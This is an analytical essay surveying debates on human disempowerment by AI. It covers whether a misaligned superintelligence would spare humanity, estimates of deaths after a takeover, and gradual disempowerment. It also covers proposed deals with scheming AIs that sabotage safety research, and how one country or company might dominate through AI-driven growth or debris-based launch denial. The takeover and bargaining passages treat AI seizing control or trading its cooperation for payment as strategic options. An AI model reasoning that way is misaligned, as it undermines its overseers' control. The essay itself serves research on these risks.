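Humanity would be permanently disempowered if AI systems left it only a preserve, a star or even a whole galaxy, although people might live very well in any of them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, says that humans are disenfranchised when they lose their influence over the course of civilisation, and incapacitated when they lose the ability to build good lives. People in a comfortable preserve would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales also concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to have extreme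 power, and that the case for expecting them to have it is still speculative.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that predicting human extinction requires a separate argument, one that explains why people scattered across the whole planet could not survive, adapt or find protection. Permanent disempowerment requires only that people lose authority to AI systems and can never get it back.

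### Why slight concern might be enough

Nesov's argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* has four steps:

1. A technologically mature superintelligence has no use for humans. Farm animals suffer because people profit from them, but an AI that gains nothing from humans has no such reason to treat them badly.
2. Keeping humans costs it almost nothing. Once they are no threat, the machinery for looking after them would use only a fraction of the resources they already had.
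3. Slight concern for humans would therefore be enough for the AI to keep them alive and let them flourish within their allotted resources.
4. Slight concern would buy only a sliver. Matter stays scarce even for a superintelligence, so any larger share would come out of something the AI wanted more.

Even with a tiny share of the universe's resources, people could have excellent lives by today's standards, because a superintelligence could use those resources about as well as physics allows. But they would never have enough matter to become minds as powerful as the strongest AI systems. Their small share would also limit how long their civilisation could last after the stars burned out.

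The third step works only if the concern exists and lasts. Nesov thinks it might come from training, because language models learn from human writing and developers try to give them acceptable values. It might resemble our concern for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us would want to save if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. Whether the concern lasts depends on how well AI systems can keep their values from drifting. Nesov suggests that the first AGIs might see superintelligence as a danger to themselves too, and delay it, perhaps for decades, until they could build successors that shared their values. One commenter expects the opposite, seeing no reason to think an AGI would prefer its present values to those of something smarter.

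The concern must also take effect early enough, because a superintelligence in a hurry might consume the biosphere before it protected anyone. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy one might let everybody die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would then keep a share, but nobody alive today would benefit from it.

People would have more protection if AI systems still had a use for them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that an AI can be misaligned and vastly stronger than humans without causing a catastrophe, for example if it has to compete with rivals for what humans produce. The worst case it considers is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity, as in Nesov's first step. People would then survive only if the AI cared about them or if there were an agreement of the kind the next section discusses.

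### The price of a little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky attacks the idea that AI systems would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the light that falls on Earth. The fraction of sunlight it would lose is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

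**fraction = πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²**

Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and orbits 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give that much, but that doesn't mean he would.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about people would need little energy to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He also expects some superintelligence to want all the light. Companies train AI to pursue hard problems tenaciously, and they would regard a system content with a single solar panel as a failure and build another.

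Several readers thought Arnault a poor example, since he has given around $100 million to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault spends money on what he wants, so whether he would pay depends much more on his preferences than on his wealth. That is a good reply to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. Nesov doesn't rely on size alone, and agrees that the argument fails unless the AI systems have some concern for humans.

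AI systems that kept people alive would also lose far more through delay than through the gap in the collectors. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, so an AI might want its matter as well as its light. But even the whole Sun is only one star in 10^22. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. If each year of delay puts one part in five billion of the affectable universe out of reach, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, or the equivalent of about 170 billion stars.

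Sparing humanity would still take only a tiny fraction of all resources. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of long-run resources, and that keeping people only as uploads, software copies of their minds, might take around a trillionth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano similarly guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), an essay by Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky.

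How slight the concern could be depends on the AI's other aims. Suppose an AI gives the whole endowment a value of 1, gives human survival a value of ε, and must give up a fraction c of the endowment to keep humans alive. If its values are linear, it spares them when

**ε > c**

If c is a billionth and ε is a millionth, the AI values sparing humanity a thousand times as much as the resources it would give up. But a preference that sounds strong can correspond to a tiny ε. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for every human it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, so it would spare the solar system. On Ord's figures, though, delay forfeits about 63,000 stars per second, so this AI would accept a delay of only about two minutes to save everyone, whereas the reader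 assumes that it would slow its expansion for their sake. An AI with satiable values could wait much longer, because it would soon run out of better uses for the stars.

### Would AI systems care at all?

Soares thinks an AI with no concern for people would have several reasons to kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, and Earth would freeze anyway once the AI enclosed or dismantled the Sun. People might also build a second superintelligence that could rival it. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with feeding that person.

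Soares believes that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, but he considers a luckier possibility in *Niceness is unnatural*. Real and visible care for others is useful among humans because people can often detect those who only pretend to care. If developers could easily instil something similar in AI, the AI might help us reach the stars and let us use "a sizable portion" of them for our own purposes. That would be one route to the larger shares in the table.

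Christiano thinks an AI that took control would quite likely care at least slightly about humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on causes they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have messy preferences, and such a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it in many ways. He could accept arguments that lower the chance to about half, but he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that makes complete indifference close to certain.

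Humans are the only example we have of minds this capable, and they evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone designing them to be. Pessimists answer that human kindness came from particular circumstances, such as living among relatives and trading favours, which machine learning does not reproduce. But parts of machine learning also favour kindness, since models learn to imitate people and developers reward them for treating people well. A single example cannot show how common kindness is among possible minds, but it makes a near-zero probability of kindness hard to defend.

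Yudkowsky and Soares presented the pessimistic case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also argues that an AI could devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" and still harm them. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s forever, or edit people to suit its other preferences, much as humans might edit parasites out of nature. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI has to care in exactly the right way, which is a small target.

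If they are right, slight concern could keep something alive without giving people good lives, and Nesov's third step would fail. But a mind that understood people and cared at all about their wishes would know that they objected to being killed or rewritten, and it could leave them alone. This argument is less reassuring over long periods, when people's wishes would conflict and change, and the AI would have to decide which to respect.

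### The odds of surviving a takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years, and that about half of the people now alive would die on average. He counts people as dead if an AI scans or alters them in ways they would reject. His estimate of extinction has three parts:

| Cause of extinction | Probability after a takeover |
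|---|---|
| Industrial expansion that AI systems don't restrain enough | 15% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| AI systems that actively want to kill or remake people | 4% |

The estimate for industrial expansion depends on Nesov's third step. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. An AI might be too impatient to wait even a month, or it might be in an industrial race with other AI systems and unable to agree on a slower pace. It might also never get round to such a minor goal, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that slight motives exist and suffice. He then allows for stronger motives and for AI systems that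 don't want rapid expansion.

Even if AI systems gained nothing in the long run from people's deaths, many people could die in the struggle for control. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover. A few days' delay would make almost no difference to the total resources AI systems get, but it could decide which of them gets those resources. He estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people.

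Others think the outlook is worse. The reader who imagined the AI trading lives against stars gives only a 10–15% chance that AI systems would have even a slight reason to keep humans, and most of that chance comes from possible dealings with aliens. Another reply to Greenblatt puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89%. It argues that a misaligned AI might never work out how many galaxies it would give up by sparing people, and that some discovery might unsettle its goals so badly that it would kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

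*The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a LessWrong post, disputes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that people could build superintelligence without everyone dying, for example by copying the brains of some trustworthy people and running billions of the copies at 100 times normal speed. A commenter replies that the title is a warning about what would happen, and that a warning about nuclear war isn't made false by the fact that countries could fire all their missiles into the ocean. Both may be right, because an AI built from trustworthy human minds would not be the kind of misaligned system that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

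Soares is less certain of extinction than the book's title suggests. Replying to Christiano in 2023, he said he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer", an alien zoo, or perhaps even a star. He thinks the difference between these outcomes and extinction matters little compared with losing the rest of the endowment, and the book's supplement describes confining humanity to a terrarium as the waste of a universe. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so warnings about AI should not overstate the chance of death.

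Nesov put the odds at about 2% for humanity capturing a significant part of the endowment, 20% for extinction and 1% for something worse, which leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment. Even if "a significant part" meant all of it, humanity's average share on these odds would be only about 2%. Almost all of that average comes from the cases where humanity succeeds, because the preserve, star or galaxy that a disempowered humanity might be left is a tiny fraction of the endowment. The dispute over whether AI systems would preserve humanity because doing so takes few resources therefore matters greatly for human survival, but it barely changes the share humanity can expect to hold.

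### Giving up control piece by piece

Humanity could also lose its share without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI did nearly all the work, workers would lose most of this income. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters.

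Humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that let AI make faster decisions. The winners could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make it harder to restore human control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

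They distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human wealth grows by 3% a year and the whole economy by 30%. After 50 years people are more than four times as rich, but their share has fallen from 100% to about one part in 110,000. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

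Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios in which people lose control to AI include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that could stop it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so fear of losing control could produce mass movements and serious conflict long before AI systems held most of the power. History supports Jedlička's view that societies seldom drift towards disaster without resisting. But resistance in one country would not be enough if its competitors carried on, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give governments far more influence over what their citizens think.

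There is also an argument that gradual disempowerment might not be so bad, because most people already have almost no influence over the economy, their government or new technology, and they are reasonably happy. It may make little difference to them whether the officials and engineers who shape their lives are human, and AI systems might do the work better. The descendants of aristocrats have lost most of their families' power but live more comfortably than their ancestors did. If humanity kept only a billionth of the affectable universe, it would still have about 20 galaxies. Rich countries give around 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid, which is about three million times as large a fraction.

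This is a good argument about living standards, but it assumes that someone would keep providing for people. Officials today can ignore any one citizen, but they still depend on citizens as a whole. Even the cruellest governments of the past needed workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat their populations. Few of the poor in rich countries inherited anything, and they live better than the poor of the eighteenth century largely because richer societies chose to share. People who no longer had any economic use would depend on similar generosity from AI systems unless their property claims survived, which a later section considers.

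Greenblatt's 25% does not measure the chance of extinction on this slower route, because his definition of a takeover excludes power that AI systems gain through deals with humans that they largely honour. Having many independent AI systems could help, since only some of them would need to care about humans. One AI with a star's worth of computers could run billions of human minds using a small fraction of its capacity. But if AI systems competed fiercely for every resource, those that used any on humans might lose out to those that didn't. Distance might ease that pressure if star systems were easy to defend, because an AI that was secure in its own star system could keep a few humans without losing out to rivals.

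## Could humans and AI systems agree to divide the resources?

Humans and AI systems could both do better by dividing the endowment than by fighting over it, as long as neither side is certain to win. An AI satisfied with a modest share might settle for far less than 1%, which would leave humanity almost everything. An AI that cared slightly about people might spare them without a bargain, but a bargain could give even an indifferent AI a reason to spare them. The main obstacle is trust, because whichever side ended up with all the power could break its promise.

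### What each side could expect from a contest

Suppose humans and AI systems each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Fighting is then worth 40% of the resources to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use this example to show why rational opponents usually have room for a deal.

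The terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the AI had only a 10% chance of winning the same war, fighting would be worth 8% of the resources to the AI and 72% to humanity. Both would gain from any agreement that gave the AI between 8% and 28%.

If a contest between humans and AI systems destroyed nothing and both sides had linear values, no deal could benefit both, as with rival civilisations at a border. Lukas Finnveden calls this a zero-sum game in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025). When a contest would destroy nothing, a deal could help both sides only if at least one preferred a guaranteed share of the resources to a gamble.

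Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking the whole endowment and gets nothing if it fails. Humanity offers it a guaranteed 1% not to try. The table compares an AI that values resources linearly with one whose returns diminish so strongly that 1% of the endowment satisfies it almost completely. Here u is the value the AI gets from a share s, on a scale where the whole endowment is worth 1.

| AI's values | Value of the gamble | Value of a certain 1% | Choice | Least it would accept | Humanity's expected share |
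|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: u = s | 0.10 | 0.01 | Gamble | 10% | 90% |
| Diminishing: u = 1 − e^(−1000s) | 0.10 | 0.99995 | Accept | 0.01% | 99% |

Without a deal, humanity's expected share is 90% in both cases. If the second AI accepts a deal, that share rises to 99%. The first AI would hold out for at least 10%, and giving it 10% would leave humanity with the 90% it could expect anyway. Humans with satiable values might still want such a deal, because it would remove a 10% risk of losing everything.

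The AI also has to believe the offer. If it thinks humanity would pay with probability q, it accepts when

**q × u(s) > 0.10**

Finnveden considers an offer of half the universe to an AI with linear values. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that humans would keep the promise, and the AI might halve that to 25% because it cannot fully trust what it sees. The offer would then be worth 12.5% of the universe to the AI, enough to deter only a takeover with about a 10% chance of success. The AI that values additional resources less and less would accept a promise of 1% of the universe if it thought the chance of humans keeping it was just over 10%.

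### Proposals for paying AI systems

The AI systems most likely to accept payment are those too weak to take over. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control. More capable systems will soon replace such an AI, and they may not share its aims. The AI could offer evidence that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or point out security holes. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

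An agreement can work even if the AI has linear values, because a third party bears the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early AI has a 1% chance of taking everything, a later AI has a 50% chance, and humanity has the remaining 49%. If the early AI gave up its own chance and helped reduce the later AI's to 20%, humanity's chance would rise to 80%. If humanity had promised the early AI 2% of whatever it won, the early AI could expect 1.6% of the resources instead of 1%, and humanity could expect 78.4% instead of 49%.

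*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) warns that if AI advances very fast, there may be little time to make a deal. Developers could control the early systems without one, and later systems might soon want more than developers could offer. Developers may also object to helping an early AI with abhorrent aims if they expect its successors to have better ones.

Another proposal is to train AI systems to want deals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, recommends giving them diminishing returns to resources, whatever their other aims. In one example, an AI values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). If it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment for staying loyal, a payment of about $394 would be enough. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would require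 about $3.94 million, still a negligible part of the endowment.

Developers who cannot reliably give an AI the right aims may not be able to give it the right attitude to risk either. According to the proposal, however, risk aversion is a much broader target and easier to reward accurately, since training can check which gamble an AI chooses. Developers could also make an AI too cautious, in which case it might steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for a larger but less certain payment. No wage would deter an AI that was surer of winning than of being paid. The hope is that weaker, risk-averse systems would come first and help to align the strong ones.

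Some AI systems may be satisfied with a small share of resources without special training. Finnveden thinks that if humans stay in control, AIs that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe may well get it without a formal promise, because perhaps one person in a thousand would give a thousandth of what they owned to such AIs if they had helped prevent a takeover. Promises matter more for AIs that want something only their developer can provide, such as control over future copies of themselves. Finnveden also estimates, very roughly, that a company's pledge of 10% of its shares to AI systems would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points.

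Salib and Goldstein would instead change the law to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. AI companies own their systems today and have good reason to shut down or reprogram one with the wrong aims, which gives a capable AI a reason to strike first. A single contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But billions of small trades could make continued peace worth more to each side than victory. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the right to copy or improve themselves freely, because that could upset the balance between the two sides.

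For such an agreement to last, humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein compare an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires a slower accountant for $300, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in earnings. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines, since people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would have no such reason, because people use energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI might let people starve.

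Legal rights therefore seem more likely to protect people during the first years of advanced AI than to give them ownership of galaxies. Even if human labour kept some value on Earth, it is hard to see what people could keep selling for billions of years to systems that could build any machine they needed.

### Why either side would keep its word

Humans would be tempted to cheat. Once an AI had revealed its plans or given up its chance of taking over, its developer could delete it and keep the payment. The AI would struggle to judge this risk, because developers control most of what it sees, can erase its memory and often test it with invented situations. Companies also can't commit future governments to handing over stars, so a promise of cosmic resources is much less credible than a promise of money.

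Small payments made immediately would be easier to trust. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks and offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment began a record of kept promises, but it gives little reason to think that payment would persuade a determined schemer to cooperate.

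Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that developers mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate AI systems they have deceived in safety tests. This would restrict useful tests, since many rely on the AI believing something false. Paying for confessions could also encourage an AI to scheme and keep the evidence to sell.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would keep its side of the bargain. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. This objection is strong against any plan in which humans hand over power first and receive their share later, but weaker against the payment proposals, in which the AI helps while humans are still in control and humans pay it afterwards. An AI waiting for its payment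 also has a reason to want humans to stay in control.

Those proposals depend on checking what the AI did. Developers can often confirm evidence of misalignment immediately, but they may need years to tell good safety research from subtle sabotage. A promise not to take over is even harder to verify. Stastny and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's weights and records so that later tools can reveal whether it cheated. The AI might behave well if it expected such an investigation to succeed, but it might also expect to take over before anyone could investigate.

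A division of the endowment would have to survive changes in power. An AI that accepted 1% could invest it, grow stronger than everyone else and demand the rest. Only some form of lock-in, through easily defended star systems or a treaty that AI systems enforced, would prevent this.

### Rewards from distant civilisations and simulators

An AI that had won would have nobody on Earth left to bargain with. Some people hope it would spare humanity anyway because of acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate each predict what the other would do and act accordingly. For example, a civilisation in an unreachable part of the universe might use some of its resources for the AI's aims if it predicted that the AI would let humans live.

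In a related version, the AI suspects that it may be in a simulation whose operators reward AIs that treat their creators well. The LessWrong essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. It also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

The probability of a reward could be tiny and still matter. If an AI has linear values, it should give up a fraction c of the endowment when

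**q × R > c**

where q is the probability that giving it up will earn a reward and R is the size of the reward, as a fraction of the endowment. One star is about 10^-22 of the endowment. If the reward would be a millionth of the endowment, the AI should leave humanity a star whenever q is above one in 10^16.

Soares objects that people who hope for such a deal misunderstand the decision theory behind it. In this kind of decision theory, an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its choice, so two such agents can cooperate even in a one-off game where each would gain by betraying the other. But they cooperate only if each one's action depends on what the other would do, so either would betray a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares thinks people who release an AI they don't understand are like the rock. They would release a treacherous AI just as readily as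 an honest one, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. If they could read its mind well enough to tell the difference, they could probably build a friendly AI instead.

Soares also doubts that an AI would spare people in the hope of a reward from simulators. Simulators might just as easily reward it for building gold obelisks, and he expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, partly because it contains far more computing power than any simulation people could build. He thinks kind civilisations elsewhere would get more for their resources by supporting places where a friendly AI already existed. He concedes that an AI might store records of human minds to sell to aliens it met, and that a star would be easier for people to obtain than a galaxy.

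Defenders of the idea reply that the other party could be humanity itself. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, history branches, and humans may keep control in some branches and lose it in others. Humans who kept control could give resources to the aims of AIs that would have spared humanity if they had won. This partly answers Soares, because these humans would care about humanity in particular, and they could use their own superintelligence to work out what each AI would have done before giving it anything. They would still need to know which AIs could have won, and the AIs would have to care about what happened in other branches and correctly predict what the humans there would give.

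Even if all that worked, an agreement could secure humanity only a small share. Suppose humans keep control in 1% of branches and the AIs have linear values. For every star that AIs left to humanity in the other 99%, the humans who kept control would have to give up at least 99 stars. They would have about 10^22, so they could secure humanity's survival in those branches with a tiny fraction of their stars. But giving up all of them would secure humanity only about 1% of the endowment there.

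## Could one country or company take most of it?

Even if AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted, most of the endowment could end up with very few people. A country with more than half the world economy might outgrow all the others without attacking anyone, if it could stop them from copying its technology. The first actor to industrialise space could gain up to two billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the Sun. Whether that lead extended to other stars would depend largely on whether the leader used it to stop rivals from launching anything.

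If one country or company took most of the resources, AI systems would have taken none for their own aims, but those resources would count as a human share only if humanity would endorse the winner's aims on reflection.

### How a lead could widen

Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI and robots could widen that lead. A country can't use its profits to manufacture more workers today, but it could if AI did the thinking and robots did the manual work. Those workers would help build still more, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

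His illustration uses hyperbolic growth:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In this invented example, a leader with 60% of world output starts out growing at 3% a year, and a bloc of everyone else at 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth rate |
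|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

At equal and steady growth rates, the leader would still have 60% in year 33. The equation gives infinite output four months after the last row, so it can only describe the period before energy, materials or the limits of technology slow growth.

### What could keep rivals level

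To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader needs more than half of world output, because its rivals can trade with each other. The United States produces about 25%, so a trading bloc of all other countries would have the larger economy and would outgrow it. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. The United States would reach roughly that share if its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

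No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon return to its earlier level. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

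Davidson takes copying more seriously. Imitating is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China catch up with richer countries in the twentieth century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also take apart any robot or chip they manage to buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by helping German factories build robots than by refusing. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation.

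A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AIs. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the world unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This is a good argument about research secrets, but it doesn't apply to products. To keep those from other countries, the leader would still have to give up most of its foreign sales, against the wishes of its own companies and many of its voters.

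Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. A democratic bloc might make that effort against authoritarian states by extending its existing controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power could also do it by using obedient AI systems to run the government and block any trade that helped rivals.

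Members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry about being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. This might deter a loose alliance. It would matter less to countries united by an ideology, or to a single country whose government could stop a region from breaking away.

### The first industry in space

On Earth, a country that reached the limits of technology first would eventually stop growing, and others would catch up. Settling space could make its lead permanent. If it had 90% of world output when settlement began and took 90% of the solar system, its rivals could later match its technology but not its resources. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

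Machinery that copies itself would also reward whoever started first. Suppose two actors begin with equal equipment and equal doubling times, take unclaimed material as they need it, and never fight. If one starts h years before the other and its industry doubles every d years, its final share is

**leader's share = 1 / (1 + 2^(−h/d))**

A one-year head start then has these effects:

| Time for industry to double | Leader's final share |
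|---|---|
| 5 years | 53% |
| 1 year | 67% |
| 3 months | 94% |
| 1 month | 99.98% |

Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for turning rock from Mercury into new solar collectors. At that pace, a year's delay hardly matters. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system. Based on the table, the answer seems to depend heavily on how quickly machines can copy themselves and whether rivals would interfere.

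The contest might also be over before anyone had built much in space. In the earlier example, the leader reaches 98% of world output by growing a hundredfold. Sunlight reaching Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, so in principle that growth could happen on Earth. A much more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat a larger industry in space, for example by taking over the software that runs its mines and collectors. But if the rivals had AI of similar quality, the one with more energy could run more of it.

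### Controlling the way up

The United States leads the world in launches by a wide margin, and SpaceX carries out five of every six American launches, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET. In a November podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is flying. Starship could also make building in orbit commercially worthwhile. Orbital data centres, for example, depend on the rocket bringing launch costs down towards $100 per kilogram, according to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*

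On the same assumptions as before, if both sides started at the same time, a 99-to-1 advantage in launched equipment would lead to a 99-to-1 division of the solar system. But the weaker side could catch up by starting 6.6 doublings earlier, which is about 6.6 years if industry doubles every year and 6.6 months if it doubles every month. Launch capacity therefore secures a lasting advantage only if the leader also starts early or stops others from launching.

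Golden Dome, the American missile shield planned under the Trump administration, could provide a way to stop them, because it would include thousands of interceptors in orbit. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* describes how satellites would detect a missile launch and direct an orbiting projectile to hit the missile. Nobody has built such a constellation yet. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) compares it to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan that needed more launches than the rockets of the time could easily provide. That problem is smaller when launches are cheap.

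An interceptor that can hit a climbing missile might also hit a rocket on its way to orbit. Forethought's episode considers whether the United States could use its lead to stop other countries from reaching orbit. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. If the system also threatened their nuclear deterrent, they would have a strong reason to act before it was complete. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it. Even unused, it could affect the terms of an agreement with China, and it might offset a Chinese industrial lead on Earth.

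A cruder method would be to fill low orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) models the chance that a rocket gets through as

**chance of success = e^(−E)**

where E is the expected number of fatal collisions on the way up. At present, E is about one in two million. Even after a severe accidental cascade of collisions, a pessimistic estimate is 0.25, so 78% of launches would still succeed. But if someone deliberately raised E to 10, it would take about 15,000 launches to have an even chance of one success.

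The note says this would take 6,000 tons of millimetre-sized grains, or about 40 Starship flights, but those figures are ten times too low because of an error in converting kilograms to tons. Its formula gives about 60,000 tons and 400 flights. At $1,000 per kilogram, that would cost about $60 billion, which a large country could afford. Forethought adds that the formula makes worst-case assumptions and that the true requirement might be 10 to 1,000 times higher. Shielding would raise it further. If shields stopped 99.9% of the dangerous grains, E would fall from 10 to 0.01 and almost every launch would succeed.

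The attacker would also lose its own satellites and route to space, so it would first need a self-sufficient base beyond Earth. Other countries would probably notice hundreds of rockets carrying sand, and launch sites are easy to sabotage. They would find it harder to stop debris at the source if it came from a base on the Moon, but loose lunar rock thrown towards Earth would need careful braking to settle into low orbit. An actor able to overcome this resistance could probably dominate Earth directly.

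### From a country to a company or a small group

A company would have to grow much faster than a country. In Davidson's example, it first gains a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all the world's thinking, but the rest of the world would still own about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machinery and kept its monopoly for another nine months, the machinery would have to double every month to overtake everyone else:

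**$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion**

Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion. He later decided that success was more plausible, because better software might greatly improve AI before the industrial race began. A company would also find it easier than a country to refuse sales that helped its rivals. But its own government would have strong security reasons to intervene, and Davidson still considers the company's success unlikely. A company that already controlled most launches might have a better chance if it sent self-copying machinery to the asteroids before it owned much of the economy on Earth.

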